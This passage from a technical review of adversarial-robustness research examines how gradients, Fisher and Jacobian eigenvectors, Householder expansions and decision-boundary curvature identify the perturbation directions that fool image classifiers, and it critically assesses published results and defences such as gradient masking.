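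The evidence on attacks is a single picture, in which noise along the first eigenvector changed the score of one digit considerably without visibly changing the digit. Ji and colleagues did not measure a fooling rate or the angle between the eigenvector and a perturbation from a standard attack. Their near-linear result suggests that averaging the gradients added little. If f is nearly linear around an image, all 667 gradients are nearly parallel, and the gradient at the clean image alone would have given almost the same direction.

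Random noise is also a poor substitute for an adversarial perturbation. Before truncation, noise with a standard deviation of 30 has a length of about 840 over 784 pixels, but its component along any one direction is below 60 in 95 percent of samples (0.24 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what happens when an attacker puts the whole length of the perturbation into one direction. It also did not include ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous, or deeper networks. Ji and colleagues planned to move on to ImageNet and much deeper architectures.

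### Eigenvectors of the Fisher information

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, average over classes instead of noise. They ask which small perturbation v changes the network's predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_K the most, and measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small v, the divergence is approximately ½vᵀGv, where

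G = Σᵢ pᵢ ∇log pᵢ(x) ∇log pᵢ(x)ᵀ

is the Fisher information matrix at x. Like C, it is an average of gradient outer products. But C averages the gradient of one function over many inputs, while G stays at one input and averages the log-probability gradients of all K classes, weighted by the network's own predictions. The attack steps along the top eigenvector, with whichever sign raises the loss.

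The vectors pᵢ∇log pᵢ add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. G therefore has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, which means nine for ten classes and one for two. For two classes, if F is the logit difference and p is the probability of the correct class, then G = p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ, and the eigenvector with the non-zero eigenvalue points along ∇F.

With more than two classes, the loss gradient and the top eigenvector of G can point in different directions. Suppose two rival classes both have logits m below that of the correct class, and the gradients of their logit differences are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The rivals are equally probable, so the loss gradient weights them equally and points along (1, 2). A step in that direction reaches the second rival after a distance of 0.56m. For a confident network, G is nearly proportional to diag(1, 4), so its top eigenvector is (0, 1),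 and a step along it reaches the same rival after 0.5m. The gradient step is longer because part of it is directed toward the first rival, which is harder to reach.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the shortest successful step along each direction, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Images and network | Mean length, gradient | Mean length, eigenvector | Success rate, gradient | Success rate, eigenvector |
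|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2.11 | 1.80 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, shortened VGG | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector shortened the perturbation by 15 percent on MNIST but by only 2 percent on ImageNet, where a single gradient was almost as good. To save time on ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues sampled classes from the predicted probabilities instead of summing over all thousand, which cut the computation from 48 seconds per image to about three.

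The gap between either of these directions and a shared one is far larger. A length of 0.47 is about 120 on the scale from 0 to 255. Kamath and colleagues' shared gradient direction fooled only 10 to 13 percent of ImageNet photographs at a length of about 1,000. The networks were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the largest eigenvalue indicates how fragile an image is. Across 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the length of the shortest successful perturbation fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. Much of this relationship may reflect the network's confidence. For a confident network with two classes, p(1 − p) is about e^(−F), where F is the margin, so the logarithm of the eigenvalue is about −F + 2 log‖∇F‖. Among images with gradients of similar length, this logarithm falls linearly as the margin grows,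 regardless of the eigenvector's direction.

Zhao and colleagues also used the 20 largest eigenvalues as features for a detector of adversarial images, although with ten classes at least 11 of the 20 are zero apart from rounding error. Depending on the attack, the detector ranked an adversarial image above an ordinary one 93 to 99 percent of the time on MNIST and 80 to 99 percent on CIFAR-10. They did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to keep the eigenvalues small.

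The eigenvector is "optimal" in their theorem only in the sense that the network does not flatten the perturbation. It need not be the shortest perturbation that works. The theorem also assumes that the gradients of the K probabilities are linearly independent, which is never true because they sum to zero, though leaving out one class would fix this.

The eigenvector describes the network only at the starting point. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) tests a remedy similar to the one Cui and colleagues use for shared perturbations. The attack takes a first step of 60 percent of the permitted length, recomputes G at the new point, and takes a second step along the new eigenvector. In an example with two inputs, where opposite corners of a square share a label, a straight step through the middle can end at a point with the original label.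 Recomputing G gained about half a percentage point over the whole square and almost one point where the curvature was strongest.

### What an iterated attack converges to

*Adversarial Training Generalizes Data-dependent Spectral Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) starts from the attack and derives the direction it should find. Let J(x) again be the Jacobian of the logits at x. The unit vector v that maximises ‖J(x)v‖ is the dominant right singular vector of J(x), and also the top eigenvector of JᵀJ. This matrix is the sum of the logits' gradient matrices at x and, unlike G, weights every class equally.

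The power method is the usual way to compute the vector. It starts with a random v, then repeatedly computes u = Jv and replaces v with Jᵀu scaled to length one. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the component along the dominant one soon becomes much larger than the rest. If the largest singular value is twice the next, five rounds increase the ratio between their components about a thousandfold.

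Projected gradient descent is similar because each of its gradients is also Jᵀu, where u now holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Roth and colleagues prove that the two procedures are identical under three conditions. The attack must maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, every permitted perturbation must stay within one affine region, and each step must be so long that it replaces the previous perturbation. Practical attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy, take short steps and cross many regions, so the theorem alone does not show that their perturbations follow the singular vectors.

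Roth and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with seven hidden layers. For 200 test images, they computed the cosine between the adversarial perturbation and each singular vector of the Jacobian at the clean image. The perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. On an untrained network, the alignment was about the same for every rank, so the pattern comes from training. Roth and colleagues plot the cosines without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge how much of a typical perturbation lies along the first direction.

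The alignment weakened as the perturbations grew longer, as expected if the Jacobian changes with distance from the input. It was stronger on adversarially trained networks, which stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation length used in training. That length was 1.75 in the L2 norm, the smallest at which the attack fooled the ordinary network on almost every image. The local map is therefore more accurate for networks on which attacks of that length succeed less often.

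A training experiment provides better evidence that these directions matter. Roth and colleagues penalised the network's response along the dominant singular vector at each training image, recomputing the vector as training went on. The resulting network was considerably more robust than an ordinary one, though less so than an adversarially trained one. A penalty on each layer's weight matrix, which does not depend on the input, gave almost no protection. Suppressing one direction per image therefore removes much of the vulnerability, but not all of it.

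Roth and colleagues argue that training against single gradient steps protects poorly because one gradient approximates the dominant singular vector poorly. The results of Zhao and colleagues give some reason for caution about that explanation. Their eigenvector weights the classes differently from the singular vector, but a single gradient also only approximates it, and on ImageNet the eigenvector was barely better than the gradient as an attack direction.

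### Directions read from the forward pass

All of these methods differentiate the network with respect to its input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids this step by using an earlier expansion. Rim, Suri and colleagues (2024) developed that expansion in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks* for a network that forecasts tsunami waves from measurements of ground movement. They also argued that unstable directions generally depend on the input and do not lie in one fixed subspace.

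The expansion begins with a single layer. Let z be the vector of inputs to its ReLUs, and |z| the same vector with every entry made positive. The output of the ReLUs is (z + |z|)/2. Since z and |z| have the same length, a mirror reflection, known as a Householder reflection, turns one into the other. If v is the unit vector along z − |z|, then |z| = (I − 2vvᵀ)z, and so

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z.

For z = (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and removing the component of z along v leaves (3, 0, 0), as expected.

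Making this substitution in every layer and ignoring the constant terms turns the network into a product of matrices. This product equals the sum of a matrix that is the same for all inputs and a matrix that depends on x, whose rank is at most the number of ReLU layers. Multiplying each ReLU layer's v by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and all earlier ones, skipping the ReLUs, gives the input directions to which the second matrix responds. A single forward pass supplies every v.

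The expansion is exact only at the input itself, although Johnson and Rim treat it as a description of the surrounding affine region. If z moves from (3, −4, −3) to (3, −3, −3), no unit switches and the ReLUs still return (3, 0, 0), but the matrix with v from the original z returns (3, 0.36, −0.48). The directions are therefore not the gradients of the logits, and experiments must test whether attacks use them.

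The experiments used a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Its max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small block, must first be rewritten as ReLU layers. The resulting subspace has seven dimensions out of 784. AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, succeeded on 28.01 percent of the test images with perturbations no longer than a tenth of the image's length. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, the success rate fell to 9.20 percent. Removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it only to 25.42 percent.

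About two thirds of the successful perturbations thus failed without their component in the subspace. Some perturbations must have been only just long enough to succeed, because removing their component in a random seven-dimensional subspace undid about 9 percent of the successes, even though that component contains less than 1 percent of a perturbation's squared length on average.

The seven directions were weak attacks on their own. Johnson and Rim stepped forward and backward along each one, at six lengths of up to 30 percent of the image's length, and report a success rate of 7.79 percent, against 1.88 percent for random vectors. The 7.79 percent is the sum of the rates at the six lengths, so it is correct only if each rate excludes images already fooled at a shorter length. With steps within AutoAttack's limit, the directions fooled at most 1.1 percent of images. The subspace contains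 an important part of most perturbations, but its individual basis vectors do not point along them.

The method's main use is in training. Johnson and Rim take the difference between the output and input of each ReLU layer and pass it through the remaining weight matrices to get a vector of changes to the logits. They add random multiples of this vector to the network's logits and penalise any loss of the original label. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 for adversarial training with 40 gradient steps. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbation lengths as a fraction of the image's length.

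| Perturbation length | Ordinary training | Householder penalty | 3-step adversarial training | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 3-step training up to a length of 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. At those lengths, however, even the undefended network classifies more than 98.6 percent of the images correctly, so a defence can improve little. The results at 0.10 are more informative. There the penalty achieves about three quarters of the improvement from 40-step training with roughly a ninth of the computation.

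They attribute the shortfall at larger lengths to units switching on or off. When a perturbation turns off one unit, the gradients of all the logits change by multiples of a single vector, the gradient of that unit's input. After many switches, the gradients can point in quite different directions from those at the clean image. A 40-step attack recomputes its gradient along the way, but the expansion keeps the on-off pattern of the clean image. This probably explains some of the shortfall, although the table shows only a small drop, from 77 percent of the improvement of 40-step training at a length of 0.05 to 73 percent at 0.15 for the penalty.

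### How many directions, and how far they hold

The following table gives L2 lengths for the four approaches on one scale, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Roth and colleagues do not state their scale, but their L∞ limit of 8/255 suggests it is the same.

| Approach | Directions per input | Distance over which it held |
|---|---|---|
| Local active subspace, Ji and colleagues | 1 at moderate noise, 2 at high noise | Nearly linear response up to about 0.24 along the first direction (MNIST) |
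| Fisher eigenvectors, Zhao and colleagues | At most 9 for ten classes | One step along the first fools the network at a mean length of 1.80 (MNIST) or 1.06 (CIFAR-10) |
| Jacobian singular vectors, Roth and colleagues | At most 10 for ten classes | Proof covers one affine region; measured alignment weakens with length (CIFAR-10) |
| Householder expansion, Johnson and Rim | 7 for their network | Removing the subspace stops two thirds of successful attacks at about 0.92; training matches 3-step training up to about 0.18 (MNIST) |

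Only Ji and colleagues get their count from a measured spectrum. The limits for the Fisher matrix and the Jacobian follow from the number of classes, and the count of seven Householder directions follows from the number of ReLU layers. Writing z as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) adds a ReLU layer to a network without changing its output, and can add a direction to the expansion.

On MNIST, there is evidence that a local description is accurate up to a distance of about 0.2, but a single step must be nearly 2 long on average to change the label. The top Fisher eigenvector still works at that distance, so a direction can remain useful well beyond the range in which the linear approximation has been checked.

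All four counts are also far below the fifty perpendicular perturbations that Paiton and colleagues found around single images. Flat boundaries would allow at most nine, so most of those fifty must reach the boundary in other affine regions, where the gradient has a different direction.

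## Measurements of curvature and of changing gradients

If the gradient turns on the way to the decision boundary, the direction in which a classifier is most sensitive can differ from the direction in which the boundary is closest. A function of two variables shows how large the difference can be:

f(u, s) = 1 − 0.5u − 4s²

The label changes where f = 0. At the origin the gradient is (−0.5, 0), which lies along u, and the boundary in that direction is 2 away. The slope along s is zero at the origin, but f falls to zero at s = ±0.5. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore travels four times as far as one who moves along s.

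Averaging over noisy copies of the input can correct this, but only if the noise is large enough. The gradient at (u, s) is (−0.5, −8s), so if s has mean zero and standard deviation σ, C is diag(0.25, 64σ²). With σ = 0.05, the entries are 0.25 for u and 0.16 for s, so the top eigenvector points along u. With σ = 0.1, the entry for s rises to 0.64, and it points along s. The top eigenvector changes direction at σ = 0.0625, which is also the radius of curvature of the contour line of f through the origin.

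The same calculation works for any quadratic f. If g is the gradient at the input, H is the matrix of second derivatives there (the Hessian), and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, then

C = ggᵀ + σ²H².

H enters C as a square, so C loses the sign of the curvature. Changing −4s² to +4s² in the example leaves C unchanged, but f then never falls below 1 along s, so there is no boundary in that direction.

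Adding more noise does not generally solve the problem either. In the example, a direction with radius of curvature R reaches the boundary after a distance of √(2mR), where m is the margin, so it gets there sooner than the gradient direction whenever R is below m/2. Noise with σ = m/2 would therefore rank the two directions correctly. But in a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, such noise has a length of about 28m, far beyond the distance over which a quadratic is likely to describe a network.

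### The boundary around single images

How often real networks behave like this depends on the shape of their boundaries, which Paiton and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10. They used two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially with perturbations of L2 length 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They repeated much of the work on a larger architecture. Around each image, they searched for fifty perpendicular perturbations that kept the pixel values valid. The search is approximate, so the boundary may be closer than the distances it returns.

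They report the networks' accuracy at several perturbation lengths for each direction in the sequence. Dividing by the accuracy on clean images gives how many of the 100 test images change label within each length.

| Perturbation length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
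| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On the ordinary network, the tenth direction is almost as effective as the first at a length of 0.25. An eigenvector that matched the first direction perfectly would be an excellent attack on that image, but it would not capture at least nine perpendicular attacks of similar length. A local active subspace would need many dimensions to contain them all. If the network is about equally sensitive in many of these directions, there may also be no eigenvalue gap to separate them, though Paiton and colleagues did not compute C.

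On the handwritten digits of MNIST, by contrast, a perturbation of length 2 was enough in the first direction for about 98 percent of images but in the tenth for only about 5 percent. For more than 95 percent of images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. A map with one or two directions, like the one Ji and colleagues found around digits, is therefore more plausible on MNIST than on colour photographs. Part of the difference comes from the pixel limits, which rule out many perturbations because most pixels in a digit are already fully black or white.

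Directions between these perpendicular axes also reach the boundary, at a distance that depends on its shape. If each of fifty axes led to its own flat piece of boundary, all at the same distance, a random direction within their span would have to go about three times as far as an axis to reach one. If the pieces joined into a rounded surface, the two distances would be about the same. Paiton and colleagues followed 100 random directions in each subspace until the label changed. Their results favour the rounded surface. They report that the distance grows slowly and smoothly as dimensions are added, and that for most images the boundary is only a little farther away between the axes than along them.

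However, they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. On the ordinary network, these made up to 60 percent of the directions in some subspaces. Long perturbations are more likely to leave the range, so the remaining distances probably understate how far away the boundary is in directions between the axes. The excluded directions are useless to an attacker who must produce a valid image.

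### How curved the boundary is

Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how sharply it bends in each direction along its surface. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, so the researchers trained versions with a smooth activation function. They used 50 images and ten perpendicular directions for each image.

The boundary was more curved within the subspaces spanned by adversarial perturbations than within random subspaces. Random noise is therefore a poor test of a first-order map's accuracy, because almost all of it falls in directions where the boundary is nearly flat. Testing f for linearity with random noise would have the same problem if the opening example had thousands of flat directions and only one like s.

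Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more so in the adversarial subspaces than in the random ones. A gradient taken at the input should therefore remain informative farther from that input, which fits the stronger alignment that Roth and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks. However, for eight of the ten classes, adversarial training also increased the variety of wrong labels near an image, so a map of the flatter network may need to include logit differences with more rival classes.

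At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. On the ordinary network, the average curvature was negative, so the boundary tended to bend away from the input. This may be partly because the search looks for the nearest boundary point. If the boundary curved towards the input with a radius of curvature smaller than the point's distance from the input, another part of the boundary would be closer. There is no such limit on how sharply the boundary can bend away.

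They argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong because they fail on a sphere, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius. This criticism is partly mistaken. A formula they take from Poole and colleagues projects the Hessian onto the boundary's tangent plane and divides by the gradient's length. On a sphere, it gives the right curvature in every tangent direction, plus a zero for the gradient direction, which is not tangent to the surface. The errors in their table come entirely from including this zero in the average, so discarding it removes them.

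They are right about a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis. As they quote it, the formula does not scale the gradient to length one before projecting. But their own formula, as printed, has a wrong index in one of its mixed second derivatives. Testing it on a sphere would not reveal the mistake, because the mixed second derivatives are zero there. They recommend rotating the axes before the calculation, and if the last axis then points along the gradient, the faulty term disappears.

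### Curvature as an explanation of universal perturbations

A universal perturbation needs curvature that many images share, whereas an attack on a single image can use any curvature near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that this shared curvature is the main reason universal perturbations can be so small.

Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from an image, and let v be a direction perpendicular to the shortest path to that point. Suppose also that, in the plane containing this path and v, the boundary lies inside a circle of radius R that touches it at the nearest point. Moving from the image along v then crosses the boundary within a distance of √(2R − 1), which is 3 for R = 5 and about 10 for R = 50. If the boundary were flat, moving along v would never cross it. The same bound holds for −v because the circle is symmetric. If the boundary curves around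 most images in this way along the same v, then v is a universal perturbation with either sign. The sign of a first-order step, by contrast, has to suit each input.

They prove a bound for each kind of boundary, with the distance to the nearest boundary point set to 1 for every image. In the flat case, suppose that the boundary normals all lie in a subspace of dimension m. Some vector in it, of length at most √(em)/δ, then changes the label of all but a share δ of the images, if each image may choose the sign. For m = 50 and δ = 0.2, this is 58 times the distance to the boundary. In the curved case, suppose that the boundary has curvature of at least κ, in their measure, along nearly all directions in an m-dimensional subspace. A single vector with a fixed sign then works at a length of

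√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

which is 6.2 for the same m and δ and κ = 0.1.

Increasing the subspace dimension m weakens the bound for flat boundaries but improves the one for curved boundaries. Both proofs pick a random vector from the subspace, and its component along the boundary's normal shrinks as m grows. That component is the only useful one on a flat boundary, but on a curved boundary it can point the wrong way and do harm. The flat bound also underestimates attacks under the first-order account, since an attacker would choose the top eigenvector over a random vector.

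Their experiment compares the two accounts directly. For a small LeNet network trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the Hessians of the logit differences at the boundary points nearest to each of 100 images and kept the leading eigenvectors. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors fooled the network on nearly 85 percent of new images, and were a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool it on most of them. The earlier universal algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. The first-order construction, which draws random vectors from the leading singular directions of the boundary normals, had clearly lower fooling rates.

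This is the best evidence that curvature can identify shared attack directions that averaged gradients rank too low. But it comes from one small network, and drawing at random from the normals' subspace biases the test against the first-order account when m is large. The perturbations found by the earlier algorithm, which has no geometric constraint, may be more informative. On both LeNet and a network trained on ImageNet, they pointed in directions where the boundary curved strongly around the images, whereas the boundary was almost flat along random directions.

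A subspace of curved directions would also explain why five runs of the algorithm on GoogLeNet gave nearly perpendicular vectors, and why the network was still vulnerable to new universal perturbations after training against ten of them.

The flat and curved accounts overlap, because gradients differ from image to image as a result of curvature. For a quadratic f, the covariance part of C is HΣH, where Σ is the covariance of the images, so strongly curved directions enter C weighted by how much the images vary along them. Photographs vary little in fine, high-frequency patterns. If those are the directions in which the boundary curves most, they will rank low in C. This might help explain why the top gradient direction fooled VGG-19 on so few images, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

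### Directions that a network needs for classifying

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) start with the same averaged Hessians, computed separately for each class, but reach a conclusion closer to the first-order account. When they moved images either way along the most positively curved direction for a class, more and more of the images received that label. Moving images along negatively curved directions took them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range.

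They then tested whether the networks need these directions by projecting images onto the span of a few directions per class and measuring the networks' accuracy on them. In many cases a fairly small number of strongly curved directions preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat ones preserved very little. Perturbations from existing attacks, including DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, had most of their length in the same curved subspaces. These attacks use only gradients, so on these networks gradients and curvature lead to much the same directions.

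This led Jetley and colleagues to suggest that the Hessians are unnecessary, and that a singular value decomposition of stacked class-score gradients would find the directions. Those directions would span the active subspace. They tested the idea with DeepFool perturbations in place of gradients, and the accuracy curves followed the earlier pattern.

But the substitution changes how the inputs are weighted. To first order, a DeepFool perturbation points along the gradient of a logit difference, and its length is the input's distance from the decision boundary. Inputs far from the boundary therefore count most, whereas C gives the most weight to those with the longest gradients. The test supports the idea that first-order information is enough to find the important subspace, but it does not show that C would rank the directions within that subspace in the same order.

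It also measured something different from the LeNet experiment. To preserve accuracy, a subspace only has to contain the useful directions, but for one random vector from it to fool the classifier on most images, nearly every direction in it must be effective. A set of gradient directions can therefore preserve accuracy even if a random vector from their span does not fool the classifier on most images.

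To test whether removing these directions reduces accuracy, Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before classification. The accuracy of the network AlexNet fell from 58 to 48 percent. The original DeepFool perturbations now fooled it on only 42 percent of images. Making them ten times larger, still only about 1.5 percent of the image's norm, raised the rate to 88 percent, so the useful directions that survived the shrinking were also open to attack.

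### Measuring local linearity

Computing Hessians for large networks is expensive, so many studies measure only how badly the first-order prediction fails. A common measure is the largest value, over all perturbations v up to a given length, of

|f(x + v) − f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀv|.

In the opening example, this maximum is 4ε² for perturbations of length ε. At ε = 0.5 it equals 1, which is the difference in f between the origin and the boundary. Finding the maximum for a network requires a separate optimisation, which can fail in the same ways as an attack.

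Rocamora and colleagues proposed a measure that takes less computation. It draws two random perturbations and compares the loss at a point between them with the value that linear interpolation would give. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applies it to 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

 

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, the average error was about a hundred times smaller for two robust networks than for an ordinary one. Of the two, the adversarially trained network had the lower error and was more robust. In both, the standard deviation across images was more than six times the mean, so a few images with large errors dominate the average. Random perturbations also mostly miss the few strongly curved directions that an attacker would look for.

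Comparing one-step and many-step attacks is a more demanding test. If f is linear out to the permitted length, a single step along the gradient is the best attack. A many-step attack that does much better is therefore evidence that the gradient changed along the way. In the example, one step of length 0.5 along the gradient lowers f only from 1 to 0.75. Repeated steps from the origin stay on the u axis, because the slope along s is zero there. But an attack that starts at s = 0.01 and takes small steps turns towards the s direction and reaches the boundary about 0.53 from the origin. This is one reason many attacks start from a random point near the input.

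*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) recounts how this gap first appeared. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to make networks fairly robust to one-step attacks. In 2018, Madry and colleagues showed that many-step attacks still fooled such networks, and that training on many-step attacks worked better. A shared active subspace computed from gradients at clean images would miss the same adversarial directions that the one-step attack misses.

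Training can also reduce the gap directly. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) adds a penalty for departures from linearity, so training needs fewer attack steps. The resulting networks were as robust as the best networks of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and training was five times faster than ordinary adversarial training.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares perturbations of robust networks' inputs found with cross-entropy loss and with a loss that adds noise to the logits. Along the cross-entropy perturbations, the lead of the correct class usually starts shrinking at once. Along those found with the noisy loss, the lead hardly changes near the clean image, yet the network ends up misclassifying the perturbed image. Like s in the opening example, these perturbations get almost no weight in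 a gradient taken at the clean image.

### One step is enough in random networks

For networks with random weights, there are proofs that the first-order picture is right. Bubeck and colleagues study a two-layer network with d inputs, k hidden units and one output, whose sign gives the label. For an input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is of order 1/√d. The gradient therefore barely changes over a distance of order 1, and a single gradient step of that length changes the label with high probability. Up to a constant factor, the step is 1/√d times as long as the input, or about 0.3 percent of its length for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The proof covers smooth activations at almost any width, and ReLUs if k is somewhat larger than d. In both cases k must not grow exponentially with d.

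For ReLUs, they add that a single direction shared by all inputs would also work. This direction, the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its output weight, is closely related to the active subspace. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, each unit is on for half of them, so the mean gradient points exactly along this sum. The squared length of the mean gradient is about 1/4, and the mean squared length of the gradient is about 1/2. The shared direction therefore accounts for about half of the eigenvalue sum of C, and a step along it has to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the input's own gradient. In this case at least, a single shared eigenvector is a good map of the directions that attacks exploit, although the attacker still has to choose the sign according to the label.

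*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the one-step result to random convolutional networks. The proof shows that, with high probability, the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least G, and the gradient changes by at most G/3 within a distance of 2a/G. Following the gradient for that distance then lowers the output by at least (2a/G)(2G/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. A more technical version of the argument covers a single step. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how their widths change, and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU.

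Adversarial perturbations in trained networks are about as small as these results predict, but the decision boundaries are more curved. For a CIFAR-10 image with every value equal to 0.5, a perturbation of 1/√d of the image's length has length 0.5, and perturbations within that length could fool the ordinary network of Paiton and colleagues on every test image. The proofs do not specify the constant, so the agreement is only rough. In a random network with one output, the boundary at this distance is nearly flat, and a step perpendicular to the gradient would hardly change the output. In the trained network, however, steps in ten mutually perpendicular directions all reached the boundary within 0.5, one more direction than flat boundaries would allow.

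The proofs show that even an untrained network can be vulnerable along its gradient, but they don't establish that the gradient remains a good guide to adversarial directions after training, especially training against one-step attacks.

### Gradient masking

In the opening example, the gradient is accurate at the origin but changes with distance. In gradient masking, the gradients are tiny or erratic almost everywhere, although the boundary is close. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, draws a general distinction between whether a boundary is near an input and whether a particular attack can reach it with the information available along its path. C is computed only from gradients, so masking can corrupt it even where the boundary does not move.

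Tiny loss gradients can make a network look robust. For example, multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't move the decision boundaries, but it makes the network far more confident, so the loss gradients at correctly classified images almost vanish. The margin computed from a logit difference and its gradient doesn't change, because both grow by the same factor.

Erratic gradients cause a different problem. For the earlier function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), the top eigenvector points along x₂, even though the ripple in that direction can never change f by more than 0.02. If the ripples point in different directions at different inputs, the eigenvalues may instead be nearly equal, and a new sample will then give different eigenvectors.

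Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the problem widely known in 2018 under the name "obfuscated gradients". They showed that attackers could circumvent defences that appeared to stop gradient-based attacks if they took the defence into account.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers by reinforcement learning and measures their gradients in detail. The network guesses a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the guess is right. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10. APGD-CE is a stronger gradient attack from the AutoAttack suite, and Square Attack uses no gradients.

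| Attack | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| APGD-CE | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Perturbations computed on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |

Reinforcement learning seems to help greatly against projected gradient descent but hardly at all against the other attacks. The attacks may have had different limits on the size of the perturbation, so the useful comparison is between the two networks in each row. The limit for projected gradient descent was an L2 length of 7, fourteen times the length at which Paiton and colleagues could fool an ordinary network on every test image. An accuracy of 56 percent at that length is much stronger evidence that the attack worked poorly than that the boundary is far away.

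Zou and colleagues found that the gradients at successive attack steps had a cosine of about 0.8 on the supervised network and about −0.2 on the other network. The attack went wrong on the other network because each step partly undid the one before. The gradients during the attack were also about a sixth as long as on the supervised network. The attack took 250 steps of length 0.3. Even if all the steps had been perpendicular to one another, they would have added up to a distance of only 4.7, short of the limit of 7.

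Zou and colleagues prove a bound on how far the margin can fall along such a path, but the bound applies only to the path that the attack takes, and another attack can take a path that lowers the margin further. When they combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training, the advantage did survive Square Attack, with 32 percent accuracy against 20 percent for adversarial training alone. That gain cannot come only from misleading gradients, since Square Attack does not use gradients.

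They did not compute C, but their figures suggest that it would be misleading. After reinforcement learning, the average gradient on clean images was only 10 percent shorter, so the sum of the eigenvalues would be a weak warning sign. But the gradient's direction varied much more under small amounts of noise. A local active subspace would probably have a flatter spectrum, which someone could mistake for evidence that the network has no particularly vulnerable directions.

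A simple check is to take a full-length step along each eigenvector and compare the change in f with the change its eigenvalue predicts. If the first-order approximation holds, a step of length ε along wᵢ should change f by about ε√λᵢ in root mean square. For the ripple, with ε = 0.3, the predicted change is 2.1 and the actual change is at most 0.02. For the opening example, with σ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the predicted change along s is 0.2, while the actual change from the origin is 1. Measuring the actual change requires only evaluations of the network, so masked gradients cannot distort it. The check can still miss an attack direction that is not among the eigenvectors tested.

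## Whether directions found on one model work on another

A direction that fools the network it was found on may depend on something specific to that network, such as its random starting weights. If the direction also fools a second network far more often than a random vector of equal length does, the two networks must share something, which probably comes from their training data and training method. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists similar features, similar decision boundaries and overlapping adversarial subspaces among the proposed explanations for this transfer. A direction that does not transfer can still be a serious weakness of the first network.

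### One vector, five networks

Cui and colleagues ran their recursive attack on five CIFAR-10 networks and tested each resulting vector on all five. The table gives the fooling rates in percent. Each column contains the results for one vector and is labeled with the network it came from.

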